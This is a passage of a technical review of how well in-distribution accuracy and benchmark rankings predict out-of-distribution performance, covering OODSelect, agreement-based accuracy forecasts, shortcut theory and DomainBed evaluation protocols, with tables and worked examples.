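| 80% | 1, 2, 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 67% | 0% |

OODSelect searches for sets like photos 5 and 6. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. For a chosen subset size S, OODSelect searches for the S examples that give the lowest correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset, with both accuracies on the probit scale.

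There are far too many possible subsets to check them all, so the search gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. It minimizes

correlation + λ(S - sum of the weights)²,

where the second term keeps the total weight close to S. The search does not change the models or their ID accuracies, and a subset with a negative correlation need not exist.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of -0.3 or lower. The chest X-ray models were trained on four public collections and classified images from a fifth by whether they showed any abnormality. The comments come from the WILDS dataset on which group DRO had helped. The rank correlations compare the models' ranking by in-distribution accuracy with their ranking on the test data.

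| Test data | Examples in the subset | Share of the test set | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, full set | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | -0.46 | 0.84 | -0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | -0.96 | 0.90 | -0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | -0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | -0.33 | 0.61 | -0.43 |
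| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | -0.54 | 0.81 | -0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | -0.40 | 0.60 | -0.54 |
| PACS | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | -0.30 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray subset covers more than half of its test set. The paper also gives that subset's correlation as -0.60 in one place. The comment subset may be larger than the table shows, because the search included no sizes between 25,000 and 50,000.

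Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold under rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers. That is too strong for hospital 5 and PACS, where the rank correlation on the subset is positive. But rank correlation also shows a weaker relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on the full test sets. On VLCS, the ordinary correlation is 0.95 and the rank correlation only 0.61. A group of very weak models can produce a high ordinary correlation even if the better models are in almost random order. This may also explain why hospital 5 has a correlation of 0.80 here, although Miller and colleagues found no precise line on Camelyon17.

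### Whether a search would find such subsets anyway

A search through more than 70,000 X-rays could, by chance, find a subset that weak models got right and strong models got wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% to choose settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the published correlations. If a subset's negative correlation were only due to chance, it should disappear in models that the search had not used.

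Similar networks could still make the same mistakes in both groups. The team therefore ran another version in which each family of networks, such as ResNets, appeared in either the search or the final test, but not both. For the chest X-rays, this weakened the correlations but did not change the conclusion.

They also compared the selected subsets with other subsets of the same size. Random sets of 55,000 X-rays and the 55,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong both had a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full test set. Small subsets of the hardest examples usually had correlations near zero, with exceptions such as -0.48 for the hardest 2,500 images from hospital 5. Searches for different subset sizes picked many of the same examples, more than chance would produce.

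These checks make luck an unlikely explanation for the larger negative correlations, but they do not establish that spurious correlations are the cause, because label errors could have a similar effect. If a healthy tissue patch is mislabeled "tumor", a good model's answer will nearly always be scored as wrong, while a model that guesses will be scored as right half the time. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the comparison with the hardest examples rules out label noise, but in a two-class task such a patch would not be among the hardest, because the weak models often match its label.

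The size of a subset can also mislead, because the correlation shows the direction of the relationship but not how many more errors the better ID models make. If all models did equally well on 90% of a subset's examples, and the better ID models did slightly worse on the other 10%, the correlation could still be close to -1. So the X-ray result doesn't mean that better ID models do worse on 77% of the X-rays.

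A user would also need to know whether future cases will resemble the subset. The team held out models but not test examples in its search, so the results do not show that the pattern extends to new X-rays from the same hospital. Descriptions of the subsets also give little help in judging the resemblance. In the X-ray subset, the prevalence of a group of findings called "Pleural Other" is 68%, compared with 61% in the full set. For other datasets, the team asked language models to describe what distinguished the selected images and found the answers inconsistent.

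ID accuracy is still a useful guide in most of these datasets for a user whose cases have the same mix as the full test set. It becomes misleading if the kind of case that OODSelect selects is much more common in deployment. Users can't detect this with OODSelect before deployment, because it needs labeled target data, and a user with enough of that data could rank the models on it directly.

### Forecasts from unlabeled data

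Unlabeled target data are easier to get than labeled data. A hospital considering a tumor detector can collect tissue images long before an expert labels them. Baek and colleagues found a way to use such data to check for a linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift. They measure how often two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. This rate, called agreement, requires no labels.

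The procedure measures how often each pair of networks gives the same prediction on ID data and on the target data, then fits a line to the two agreement rates on the probit scale. On the shifts where accuracy followed a tight line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On FMoW, R² was 0.998 for accuracy and 0.995 for agreement. On Camelyon17, where accuracy did not follow a line, the figures were 0.263 and 0.226. A loose agreement line is therefore a reason not to rank models by ID accuracy.

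If the agreement line is tight, the user can use it to forecast a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy from its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The agreement line for CIFAR-10.2 has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of -0.226. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, it gives a forecast of 80% OOD accuracy. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 76%.

This simple forecast always ranks models in the same order as ID accuracy. A more detailed version also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the target data, so it can change the order. These are its average errors in percentage points:

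| Test data | Average error |
|---|---|
| FMoW | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 |

Baek and colleagues say that the error is at most 2 points where agreement follows a line, but CIFAR-10.2 is a clear exception in their own results. A user can still detect a large drop from an estimate that is off by 1 or 2 points, but an error of that size is larger than many of the differences between training methods.

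The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.995 between forecast and actual accuracy for one network across many types and strengths of image corruption. This is evidence that the method can be used to rank conditions by how hard they are for a given network, but not that it can be used to pick the best network. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, so the method can't be used for the tree models that did well in TableShift.

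Like any method that works without target labels, agreement between networks can fail to detect concept shift. Two networks that both rely on color in Colored MNIST would agree on almost every test digit and get most of them wrong.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forecasting methods, including agreement, on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. Several methods use a model's confidence. One of them sets a confidence threshold on ID data and forecasts accuracy as the share of target examples above that threshold. Other methods produce only a score that should be higher for more accurate models, so *ODP-Bench* compared methods by the rank correlation between forecast and true performance.

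Most of the methods did well on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur but generally failed on natural shifts. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier studies relied mainly on models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and seldom tested datasets used for domain generalization or subgroup shifts. Success in those studies is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data from a new hospital or camera.

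ODP-Bench includes Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert to test subgroup shifts. In each dataset, the target data contain only the subgroup on which models usually do worst. Confidence may not be a reliable guide to accuracy here, since a model that relies on the background can be confident but wrong about a water bird on land. Exact rankings would also be hard to verify. The CelebA subgroup has 180 photos, so the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 3.4 points.

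ODP-Bench also provides limited evidence about training methods because of the models it includes. For the domain generalization and subgroup datasets, each setting has 30 models: two network designs, each with three sets of pretrained weights and five random seeds. Forecasting the ranking of these models well would mostly mean distinguishing between the six combinations of design and pretrained weights.

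### Other measures of reliability

Users may need more from a model than accuracy under shift. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory compared five measures of reliability on more than 500 models, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The tasks were recognizing animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. The five measures were accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on moderately shifted data, detection of inputs very different from the familiar data, the match between confidence and actual accuracy, and resistance to deliberate tampering with the input.

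Almost every change to training improved only one of the five. For instance, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected accuracy under moderate shift, but did not clearly improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs or the quality of the confidence estimates. A hospital that needs a detector to refer uncertain cases to a doctor could therefore choose badly if it relied on a ranking by OOD accuracy alone. The team warns that improvements in measured reliability might likewise not affect real-world performance.

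Pretraining was the main exception. Pretrained models did better on the reliability measures overall but had slightly lower ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues had found that pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy on the datasets they examined, so it does not always lower ID accuracy. When it does, a user who selects models by ID accuracy alone could reject the pretrained ones even though they are more robust.

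## When a benchmark's ranking can carry over: the theory

Suppose a prediction task has two useful features. One is stable and agrees with the correct label 80% of the time, wherever the data come from. The other is a shortcut, a feature whose link to the label is a spurious correlation, and it agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training data. Model A uses only the stable feature and model B only the shortcut, so each model is as accurate as its feature:

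| Data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 80% | 90% |
| Benchmark's OOD test | 80% | 85% |
| Deployment | 80% | 70% |

B loses five points between the training sources and the benchmark but still beats A there by five. In deployment, A beats B by 10. The ranking flips at the point where the shortcut agrees with the label 80% of the time, so the benchmark's ranking carries over if the benchmark and the deployment are on the same side of that point and reverses if they are on opposite sides.

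The two shifts don't have to be equally large. A benchmark where the shortcut agreed only 20% of the time would exaggerate A's lead to 60 points, but would still rank the models correctly for this deployment.

### When a shift exposes a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the OOD test. This could explain why ordinary training, which uses any correlation that lowers its average error, did about as well as the specialized methods when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them.

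Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). In a 2019 study, researchers trained a model to recognize collapsed lungs in medical images. Many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue.

A test at a second hospital might not reveal this. Suppose that at both hospitals, 80 of every 100 images of collapsed lungs show a tube. A model that looks only for tubes would find 80 of the 100 at either hospital. In an emergency room, where nobody has treated the patients yet, it would find none.

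*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives a condition under which a benchmark is a reliable test. The non-causal correlations in the training data must either reverse in the OOD data or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there. This ratio is the strength of a feature's link to the label relative to the feature's random variation.

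How much is enough depends on what else the model uses. Most models combine features, so we add a model C that uses both the stable feature and the shortcut. Let the label Y be +1 or -1, and let each feature equal its strength times Y, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. A feature of strength μ used alone is then right with probability Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Strengths of 0.84 and 1.28 make the two features right 80% and 90% of the time, respectively.

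If the noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the other, the best weights in training are the strengths themselves. When the shortcut's strength changes to m, the accuracy of model C is

Φ((0.84² + 1.28m) / √(0.84² + 1.28²)).

| Accuracy of the shortcut alone (B) | Stable feature alone (A) | Both features (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 93.7% |
| 85% | 80% | 90.8% |
| 70% | 80% | 81.6% |
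| 60% | 80% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 80% | 27.1% |

C beats A until m falls to about 0.45, which is roughly 35% of the shortcut's strength in training. At that point the shortcut alone is right 67.5% of the time. A benchmark that weakens the shortcut less than this will rank C above A, no matter how much C's accuracy drops. In the original deployment, where the shortcut is right 70% of the time, A beats B but loses narrowly to C.

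The same example shows why accuracy on the line should disappear when a shift meets the condition. Going from A to C raises ID accuracy from 80% to 93.7%. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time under shift, OOD accuracy also rises, from 80% to 90.8%, and the models lie on an upward line. If the shortcut is right only 10% of the time, OOD accuracy falls to 27.1%. Real models also differ in how well they use stable features, which moves both accuracies in the same direction. The overall correlation may therefore be weak rather than negative. For this reason, Salaudeen and colleagues treat a strong positive correlation as a sign that the benchmark is misspecified.

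### Which datasets pass

The team applied its conditions to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Stanford HAI reports that many of the image datasets failed the conditions because they showed accuracy on the line. The team also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, the WILDS collection of online comments.

Results from the studies in the previous section give a rough idea of how individual datasets would fare under the correlation test. The verdicts below apply the test to those published results and are not the team's own:

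| Dataset | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Nearly exact line | Fails |
| FMoW | Nearly exact line | Fails |
| Civil Comments, whole test set | Correlation of 0.98 | Fails |
| VLCS | Correlation of 0.95 | Fails |
| Terra Incognita | Correlation of 0.89 | Fails |
| PACS | Correlation of 0.81 | Probably fails |
| Camelyon17 | Varies with the hospital and the models | Unclear |
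| Waterbirds | Clear trade-off | Passes |
| arXiv titles from Wild-Time | Clear trade-off | Passes |

Civil Comments fails as a whole, even though it contains spurious correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues used the OODSelect search to find a large subset of the comments where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were strongly negatively correlated, so whether the benchmark passes can depend on which comments are scored.

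Results on Colored MNIST also depend on which domain is held out. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline methods did poorly only in the domain where the link between color and label is reversed, so only that domain tests whether a model depends on color in a harmful way.

An average over domains or datasets can hide a reversed ranking on one of them, so Salaudeen and colleagues advise against relying on averages. Suppose a suite has three datasets, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in two of them and 65% in the third. Model B, which follows the shortcut, averages 81.7%, while model A, which ignores it, scores 80% on each dataset. B has the higher average, although A beats it by 15 points on the only dataset where the shortcut is harmful.

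The correlation test can also be wrong in both directions. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates diversity shift, in which new kinds of input appear, from correlation shift, in which the link between a feature and the label changes. It estimated correlation shift at 0.00 for both PACS and Camelyon17. If that is right, the scattered results on Camelyon17 are not due to a shortcut that failed at the new hospital. Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy data and irrelevant features alone can break the line, so the absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts.

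An upward line also does not prove that a dataset has no shortcut. If every model in the plot relied equally on the same shortcut and the models differed only in how well they used stable features, the models with higher ID accuracy would also have higher OOD accuracy, even if the shortcut lowered each model's OOD accuracy by 20 points.

Sanyal and colleagues also added random label errors to a version of FMoW that has an artificial link between region and label. They trained several networks on it and tested them on the ordinary WILDS test set. ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related when the networks fitted every training label, including the errors. The relation was positive when the networks did not fit the data completely, and more strongly positive without the label errors. The artificial link was present in the training data in all three cases.

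Research on question answering, where some of the shortcuts that models use are already known, provides more direct evidence. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared OOD test results with models' reliance on these shortcuts. Some OOD datasets estimated robustness to shortcuts much better than others, and some did worse than a simple ID test. The researchers attribute this partly to shortcuts that the training and OOD datasets share, the same problem as in the two-hospital example.

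The best method can differ even between benchmarks that contain harmful shortcuts. Bell and colleagues found only a mild correlation between methods' scores on Waterbirds and on CelebA. Such a benchmark can therefore show whether a method handles one shortcut, but a user still needs a reason to think the shortcut in deployment is similar.

### Deployments where the shortcut still works

Koyejo and Salaudeen object to benchmarks with accuracy on the line mainly for uses such as medical diagnosis, where a failed shortcut can do serious harm. But a benchmark that fails their test may still represent many ordinary deployments. If a hospital wants to find old images of collapsed lungs for a research project, most of those patients will have had chest tubes, and a model that uses the tube as a shortcut will find more of them than one that doesn't. The benchmark would be suitable for choosing a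 model for this job, though not for measuring robustness to shortcuts.

A user who doesn't know whether the shortcut will hold can weigh the two cases. Return to models A and B, and let p be the probability that the shortcut is right 85% of the time in deployment rather than 70%. B's expected lead in points is

5p - 10(1 - p) = 15p - 10,

so B is the better choice on average only if p is above 2/3. This treats all errors as equally costly. A missed collapsed lung is usually worse than a false alarm, and a hospital might prefer A even at p = 0.9 if B's extra errors were mostly missed cases.

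A model may also be able to keep a shortcut and correct its use of it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* presents a method that adjusts how a model uses unstable features after deployment, without new labels. The method treats predictions from the stable features as provisional labels and uses them to learn how the unstable features relate to the label in the new setting. Its theoretical guarantee requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among cases with the same label.

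With models A and B, this idea leads to a simple check. Let q be the share of deployment cases in which the shortcut is right. If the features are independent given the label and A is still right 80% of the time, the two models give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

At the turning point, q = 0.8, the two models agree on 68% of cases. If they agree less often than that, A is the better model. In the deployment in the first table, they would agree on 62%. Users could measure this agreement without any labeled cases.

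The independence assumption could easily fail for collapsed lungs. If doctors insert tubes mainly for large collapses, which are also easier to see on an X-ray, a model that relies on the lung's appearance and one that relies on the tube will tend to get the same cases right. They would agree more often than the formula predicts, and the user would overestimate how well the shortcut works.

### When the benchmark has the wrong mix of difficulty

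The order of two models can also change without any shortcut, simply because the cases in deployment are harder or easier than those in the benchmark. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on how much this can change the gap between the models. The result uses these quantities:

- z is the difficulty of an item, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest.
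- Δ(z) is the first model's expected score minus the second's on items of difficulty z.
- ν and μ are the distributions of difficulty in the benchmark and in the target, meaning the cases the user cares about.
- D_B and D_μ are the averages of Δ(z) over those two distributions, so they are the gaps between the models on the benchmark and on the target.
- W₁(ν, μ) is the Wasserstein distance. If one moved the benchmark's items along the difficulty scale until they had the target's distribution, it is the smallest average distance they would have to move.
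- L limits how quickly the gap can change with difficulty. Between any two difficulties, Δ changes by no more than L times the distance between them.

The theorem is then

|D_B - D_μ| ≤ L × W₁(ν, μ).

For example, suppose the first model leads by 10 points on the easiest items and trails by 20 on the hardest, and the gap changes linearly in between. Then Δ(z) = 0.10 - 0.30z and L = 0.30. If the benchmark's average difficulty is 0.2, the first model leads there by 4 points. If every deployment case is 0.1 harder than its benchmark counterpart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 and the gap can change by at most 3 points. The first model therefore stays ahead, in this case by 1 point. If every case is 0.2 harder, the gap can change by up to 6 points, and the first model ends up 2 points behind.

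The model that leads on the benchmark therefore also leads on the target if its benchmark lead is larger than L × W₁. Sun and colleagues state the condition in terms of the lead on the target, which a user doesn't know, but the same inequality also gives this condition on the benchmark lead.

Many published leads are too small to meet the theorem's condition. At a Wasserstein distance of 0.10, the theorem guarantees that CORAL keeps its 0.9-point lead in DomainBed only if L is below 0.09, that is, if its advantage over ordinary training varies by less than 9 points between the easiest and the hardest photos. The order may still hold when a lead fails the condition, because the theorem describes the worst case.

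A distance of 0.10 is not unusual. Sun and colleagues examined 25 language-model benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and medicine, and 10 were at least that far from an even spread of difficulty, though none was a distribution-shift benchmark. They used an even spread as the target because it is the neutral choice when nothing is known about future cases. A hospital that knows its usual mix of easy and hard cases should use that mix instead. The theorem covers scores that are averages over items, so it does not apply directly to macro F1, or to worst-group accuracy when the worst group differs between models.

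The theorem also assumes that the expected gap between the models depends only on an item's difficulty, whether the item comes from the benchmark or from deployment. This assumption can fail when there is a shortcut. Suppose every item in both places has a difficulty of 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is then zero, so under the theorem the gap cannot change. But if the shortcut becomes less reliable in deployment, a 5-point lead for model B can still turn into a 10-point lead for model A.

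Let Δ_B(z) and Δ_μ(z) be the gaps at difficulty z in the benchmark and in the target. Without the assumption, the limit becomes

|D_B - D_μ| ≤ L × W₁(ν, μ) + average over the target of |Δ_B(z) - Δ_μ(z)|.

The added term is 15 points in the example, and a user can estimate it only with labeled target data. WhyShift makes a similar division between X shift and Y|X shift.

Sun and colleagues estimate each item's difficulty from the answers of several models, using a formula in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. This puts all models on a single scale, but an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a tube would be hard for a model that relies on tubes and could be easy for one that relies on the lung itself, so no single difficulty value fits both models.

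A benchmark can also miss an improvement because it has no items at the relevant difficulty. If no item has a difficulty between 0.6 and 0.8, a method that helps only in that range will score the same as ordinary training, however many times researchers repeat the test. Sun and colleagues prove that the widest such gap limits which local improvements a benchmark can reliably detect. This matters for robust methods because their benefits may be concentrated on unusual cases.

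### Whether the training data can reveal the shortcut

A test can be suitable even if no method passes it. If the shortcut in the first example agreed with the label 90% of the time in every training domain, it would look as stable as the feature that agreed 80% of the time, and more accurate. No amount of training data would reveal that the shortcut was less stable.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the input consists of an invariant part, which has the same relation to the label in every domain, and a spurious part, whose relation to the invariant part differs between domains. They analyze when a method can tell the two parts apart. They measure the diversity of the domains by γ. For inputs with the same invariant part, they find how far the average value of each spurious feature differs between domains, then combine the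 largest differences into γ. When γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant part.

When γ is larger, the amount of data needed depends on its square. In a simplified setting with normally distributed features, the number of examples needed from each domain is proportional to

k(d - k) / (|E|γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions of the input, k is the number of dimensions in the invariant part and |E| is the number of domains. Compare two domains with γ = 0.4 and eight domains with γ = 0.1. The eight similar domains need four times as many examples each, and 16 times as many in total. A company would thus learn more from two very different shops than from eight that resemble one another. The domains must also vary in the right ways, because a collection with many different backgrounds but the same lighting gives a method no way to learn that lighting is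 a shortcut.

Even with diverse domains, finding the invariant part may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search could find it from a reasonable amount of data, but only in exponential time. Any fast method that found it would also solve another problem that they assume no fast method can solve. That assumption is unproven and the problems are specially constructed, so the result does not establish that the photos in DomainBed present the same difficulty.

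The role of diversity helps explain why specialized methods can win on synthetic data but not on most of DomainBed. Researchers who build synthetic datasets usually make the shortcut vary between the training domains, so a method can detect that it should be ignored. They then reverse the shortcut in the test, so a method that ignores it does better. In PACS, the domains differ in style, but *OoD-Bench* detected no correlation shift. A method that looks for changes in the link between features and label would find little there, and ordinary training would lose little by using every correlation.

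Colored MNIST shows that a synthetic dataset can also provide too little diversity. In its two usual training domains, color matches the label 90% and 80% of the time, which gives correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, a difference of only 0.2. The TCRI paper reports the effect of adding a fourth domain. Accuracy on the reversed domain remained very different from accuracy on the others if color had the usual link to the label in the new domain. But when the new domain's link was also reversed, with a correlation of -0.6, the accuracies moved much closer together, because the shift that had caused catastrophic failures was no longer so unlike the training data.

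Theoretical advantages may also fail to appear in practice. *Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several specialized methods have a property that should help them ignore spurious correlations when some training labels are wrong. Its experiments on synthetic and real datasets with added label errors gave no clear evidence that this property generally improves performance. The paper discusses the difficulty of meeting the theory's conditions in practice.

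Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how diverse the domains are before blaming a method for failing. For their practical measure, they compute each feature's correlation with the label in every domain, take the difference between the highest and lowest values, and report the median difference over all features. This requires labels only from the training domains. But a median can miss a single important shortcut. If one feature in a thousand tracked the chest tube and its correlation with the label varied widely between hospitals, the median would hardly change.

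## Do method rankings survive a change of test protocol?

Researchers can reasonably test the same methods on the same data under different protocols, for example by starting from a different pretrained network or choosing hyperparameters by another rule. If the ranking of the methods changes with the protocol, a user has little reason to expect either ranking to hold in deployment.

### How information about the test domain leaks

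On most of DomainBed's datasets, even ordinary training starts from a network pretrained to classify the labeled photos in ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* argues that this can leak information about the test domain. If that domain consists of ordinary photos, the network has already learned from many labeled pictures like them.

To look for such a leak, the team trained a pretrained ResNet-50 in two ways. Fine-tuning updates the whole network on the training domains. Linear probing retrains only the last layer, so the features still come from ImageNet. If the network learned the task mainly from the training domains, fine-tuning should win. These are the accuracies in percent, with a measure of how much each test domain differs from ImageNet (the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the image features of two collections):

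| Test domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photos | 79.7 | 75.7 | 57 |
| Office-Home, art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 62 |
| Office-Home, product images | 77.7 | 73.9 | 78 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 50.3 | 51.1 | 92 |
| PACS, photos | 97.7 | 97.4 | 104 |
| PACS, paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 | 128 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 | 149 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 | 210 |

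Linear probing does best on domains that resemble ImageNet and fails badly on sketches. Across Office-Home it beats fine-tuning by 2.4 points, which is close to the 2.2 points by which CORAL beats ordinary training on that dataset. A method could therefore rank higher by preserving ImageNet features, without learning anything more from the training domains.

The team's remedy is self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from the ImageNet pictures without their labels. With one such network, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning scored 57.3% on Office-Home and linear probing scored 43.4%. The team takes this gap as a sign that less information leaks. But MoCo-v2 was still trained on the ImageNet pictures, and the gap may instead arise because its features suit a linear classifier less well.

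Information can also leak through the choice of hyperparameters. Even under DomainBed's training-domain validation, researchers who know the test scores can narrow the range of settings before the official search. To estimate the possible gain, the team compared training-domain validation with the oracle rule. On the grass, outdoor and water photos of NICO++, choosing the best settings separately for each domain raised average accuracy by 1.26 points, which is more than CORAL's lead in DomainBed.

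The oracle rule's gain shrinks if the same model must be used on several test domains. On the autumn, rock and dim photos, it fell from 0.49 points to 0.10, because the settings that were best overall helped on autumn and rock but lowered the score on dim by half a point. The team therefore recommends testing each model on several domains. On half of DomainNet there was little gain to reduce, since the oracle rule added only 0.07 points even with a single test domain.

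### Ten methods on four leaderboards

The Tsinghua team then compared ten methods under the revised protocol, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both with self-supervised pretraining. It held out two domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++, and one at a time on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, which have only four domains each. It also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, the only two datasets large enough for that.

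The table gives each method's rank, with its average accuracy in parentheses. The last column, computed from the detailed scores in the appendix, covers only DomainNet and NICO++. Fishr and MMD are new to this comparison. Fishr makes the training gradients vary less between domains, and MMD aligns the distributions of features. RSC pushes a network to use features that are harder to learn.

| Method | Old: supervised ResNet-50 | Self-supervised ResNet-50 | Self-supervised transformer | ResNet-50 from scratch |
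|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 (72.9) | 1 (69.0) | 1 (73.8) | 2 (46.4) |
| CORAL | 2 (70.9) | 3 (67.8) | 3 (71.9) | 9 (40.1) |
| Fishr | 3 (70.2) | 8 (65.4) | 6 (71.8) | 4 (41.4) |
| SagNet | 4 (70.2) | 9 (65.2) | 9 (71.2) | 8 (40.6) |
| Mixup | 5 (69.6) | 4 (66.3) | 4 (71.9) | 1 (46.6) |
| Ordinary training | 6 (69.6) | 6 (65.7) | 5 (71.8) | 5 (41.2) |
| RSC | 7 (69.0) | 2 (67.9) | 2 (72.0) | 3 (42.3) |
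| Group DRO | 8 (67.6) | 10 (64.9) | 8 (71.3) | 10 (39.6) |
| IRM | 9 (67.5) | 7 (65.5) | 7 (71.6) | 6 (41.0) |
| MMD | 10 (65.8) | 5 (65.9) | 10 (67.0) | 7 (40.8) |

RSC rises from seventh to second on both self-supervised leaderboards, while SagNet drops from fourth to ninth. The old ranking has a rank correlation of 0.33 with the self-supervised ResNet-50 ranking and 0.60 with the transformer ranking. The two self-supervised rankings correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.79.

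These changes could also have causes other than leakage. Most of the old scores came from DomainBed's public leaderboard and earlier papers, and the team trained for longer on DomainNet because 5,000 steps were not enough. The team also changed the search range for MMD's penalty, since the old range kept the model from learning. MMD's score on DomainNet rose from 23.4% to 39.3%, which accounts for its entire move from tenth place to fifth.

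NICO++ allows a cleaner comparison because it was never part of DomainBed, so the team had to run the methods itself. The rank correlation between method results on NICO++ with supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50 is still only 0.38. RSC moves from sixth to second and SagNet from fourth to last, so scores borrowed from DomainBed cannot explain all of the changes in ranking.

Some rank changes reflect tiny differences in score. On the transformer leaderboard, second and seventh place are 0.4 points apart, and RSC leads ordinary training by about 0.1 points. RSC's 2.2-point lead with ResNet-50 is better evidence that it outperforms ordinary training. Inconsistent reporting can also affect rank. The summary lists SagNet at 59.2% on Office-Home with self-supervised ResNet-50, but its four domain scores in the appendix of *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* average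 61.2%, which would move it from ninth to seventh.

The team prefers self-supervised pretraining partly because its rankings agree better with those from training from scratch, where nothing can leak from ImageNet. With self-supervised pretraining, the rank correlation is 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 0.60 for the transformer, compared with 0.26 for supervised pretraining. This is weak support, because the correlation between random orderings of ten methods has a standard deviation of 0.33, about the size of the difference.

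Training from scratch is also far from what most users do. Without pretraining, ordinary training scores 49.1% on NICO++, against 77.5% with supervised pretraining. Mixup's lead over ordinary training grows from 1.4 points with pretraining to 9.7 without it, perhaps because blended examples help more when a network has not been pretrained. CORAL, the best method in the original DomainBed comparison, falls below ordinary training when both start from scratch.

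Which leaderboard a user should follow depends on how they plan to deploy the model. The team advises using the strongest available pretrained network when the aim is accuracy rather than a fair comparison of methods. If a shop will fine-tune a supervised ImageNet model on photos of fruit, its setup is closest to that of the old leaderboard, and any benefit from ImageNet pretraining will remain after deployment.

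SWAD's ranking is the most stable. It beats ordinary training on all four leaderboards, by 2.0 to 5.2 points, although the paper is wrong to say that it always comes first. Mixup beats it by 58.8% to 55.3% when models are trained from scratch on NICO++. These results show only that SWAD's lead over ordinary training holds across several ways of training on these datasets. The model that detects collapsed lungs by their chest tubes could rank first in every re-run and still fail in an emergency room, because changing the pretraining or validation rule would not remove the tubes from the test images.

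### Dividing a method's error

A leaderboard gives one error rate per method, which hides why a different starting network might help. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split that rate into four parts. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier, its last layer, and make four measurements:

- E₀ is the model's error on the training domains.
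- E₁ is the error on the test domains if the researchers keep the features but fit the best last layer for those domains.
- E₂ is the error on the test domains with the best single last layer for the training and test domains together.
- E₃ is the model's actual error on the test domains.

The total is then

E₃ = E₀ + (E₁ - E₀) + (E₂ - E₁) + (E₃ - E₂).

The parts measure, in order, failure to fit the training data, features that don't separate the classes in the test domains, features that need different classifiers in different domains, and a poor choice of classifier. In an invented example, two methods both have a test error of 30%:

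| | E₀ | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5% | 9% | 12% | 30% |
| Method B | 5% | 25% | 27% | 30% |

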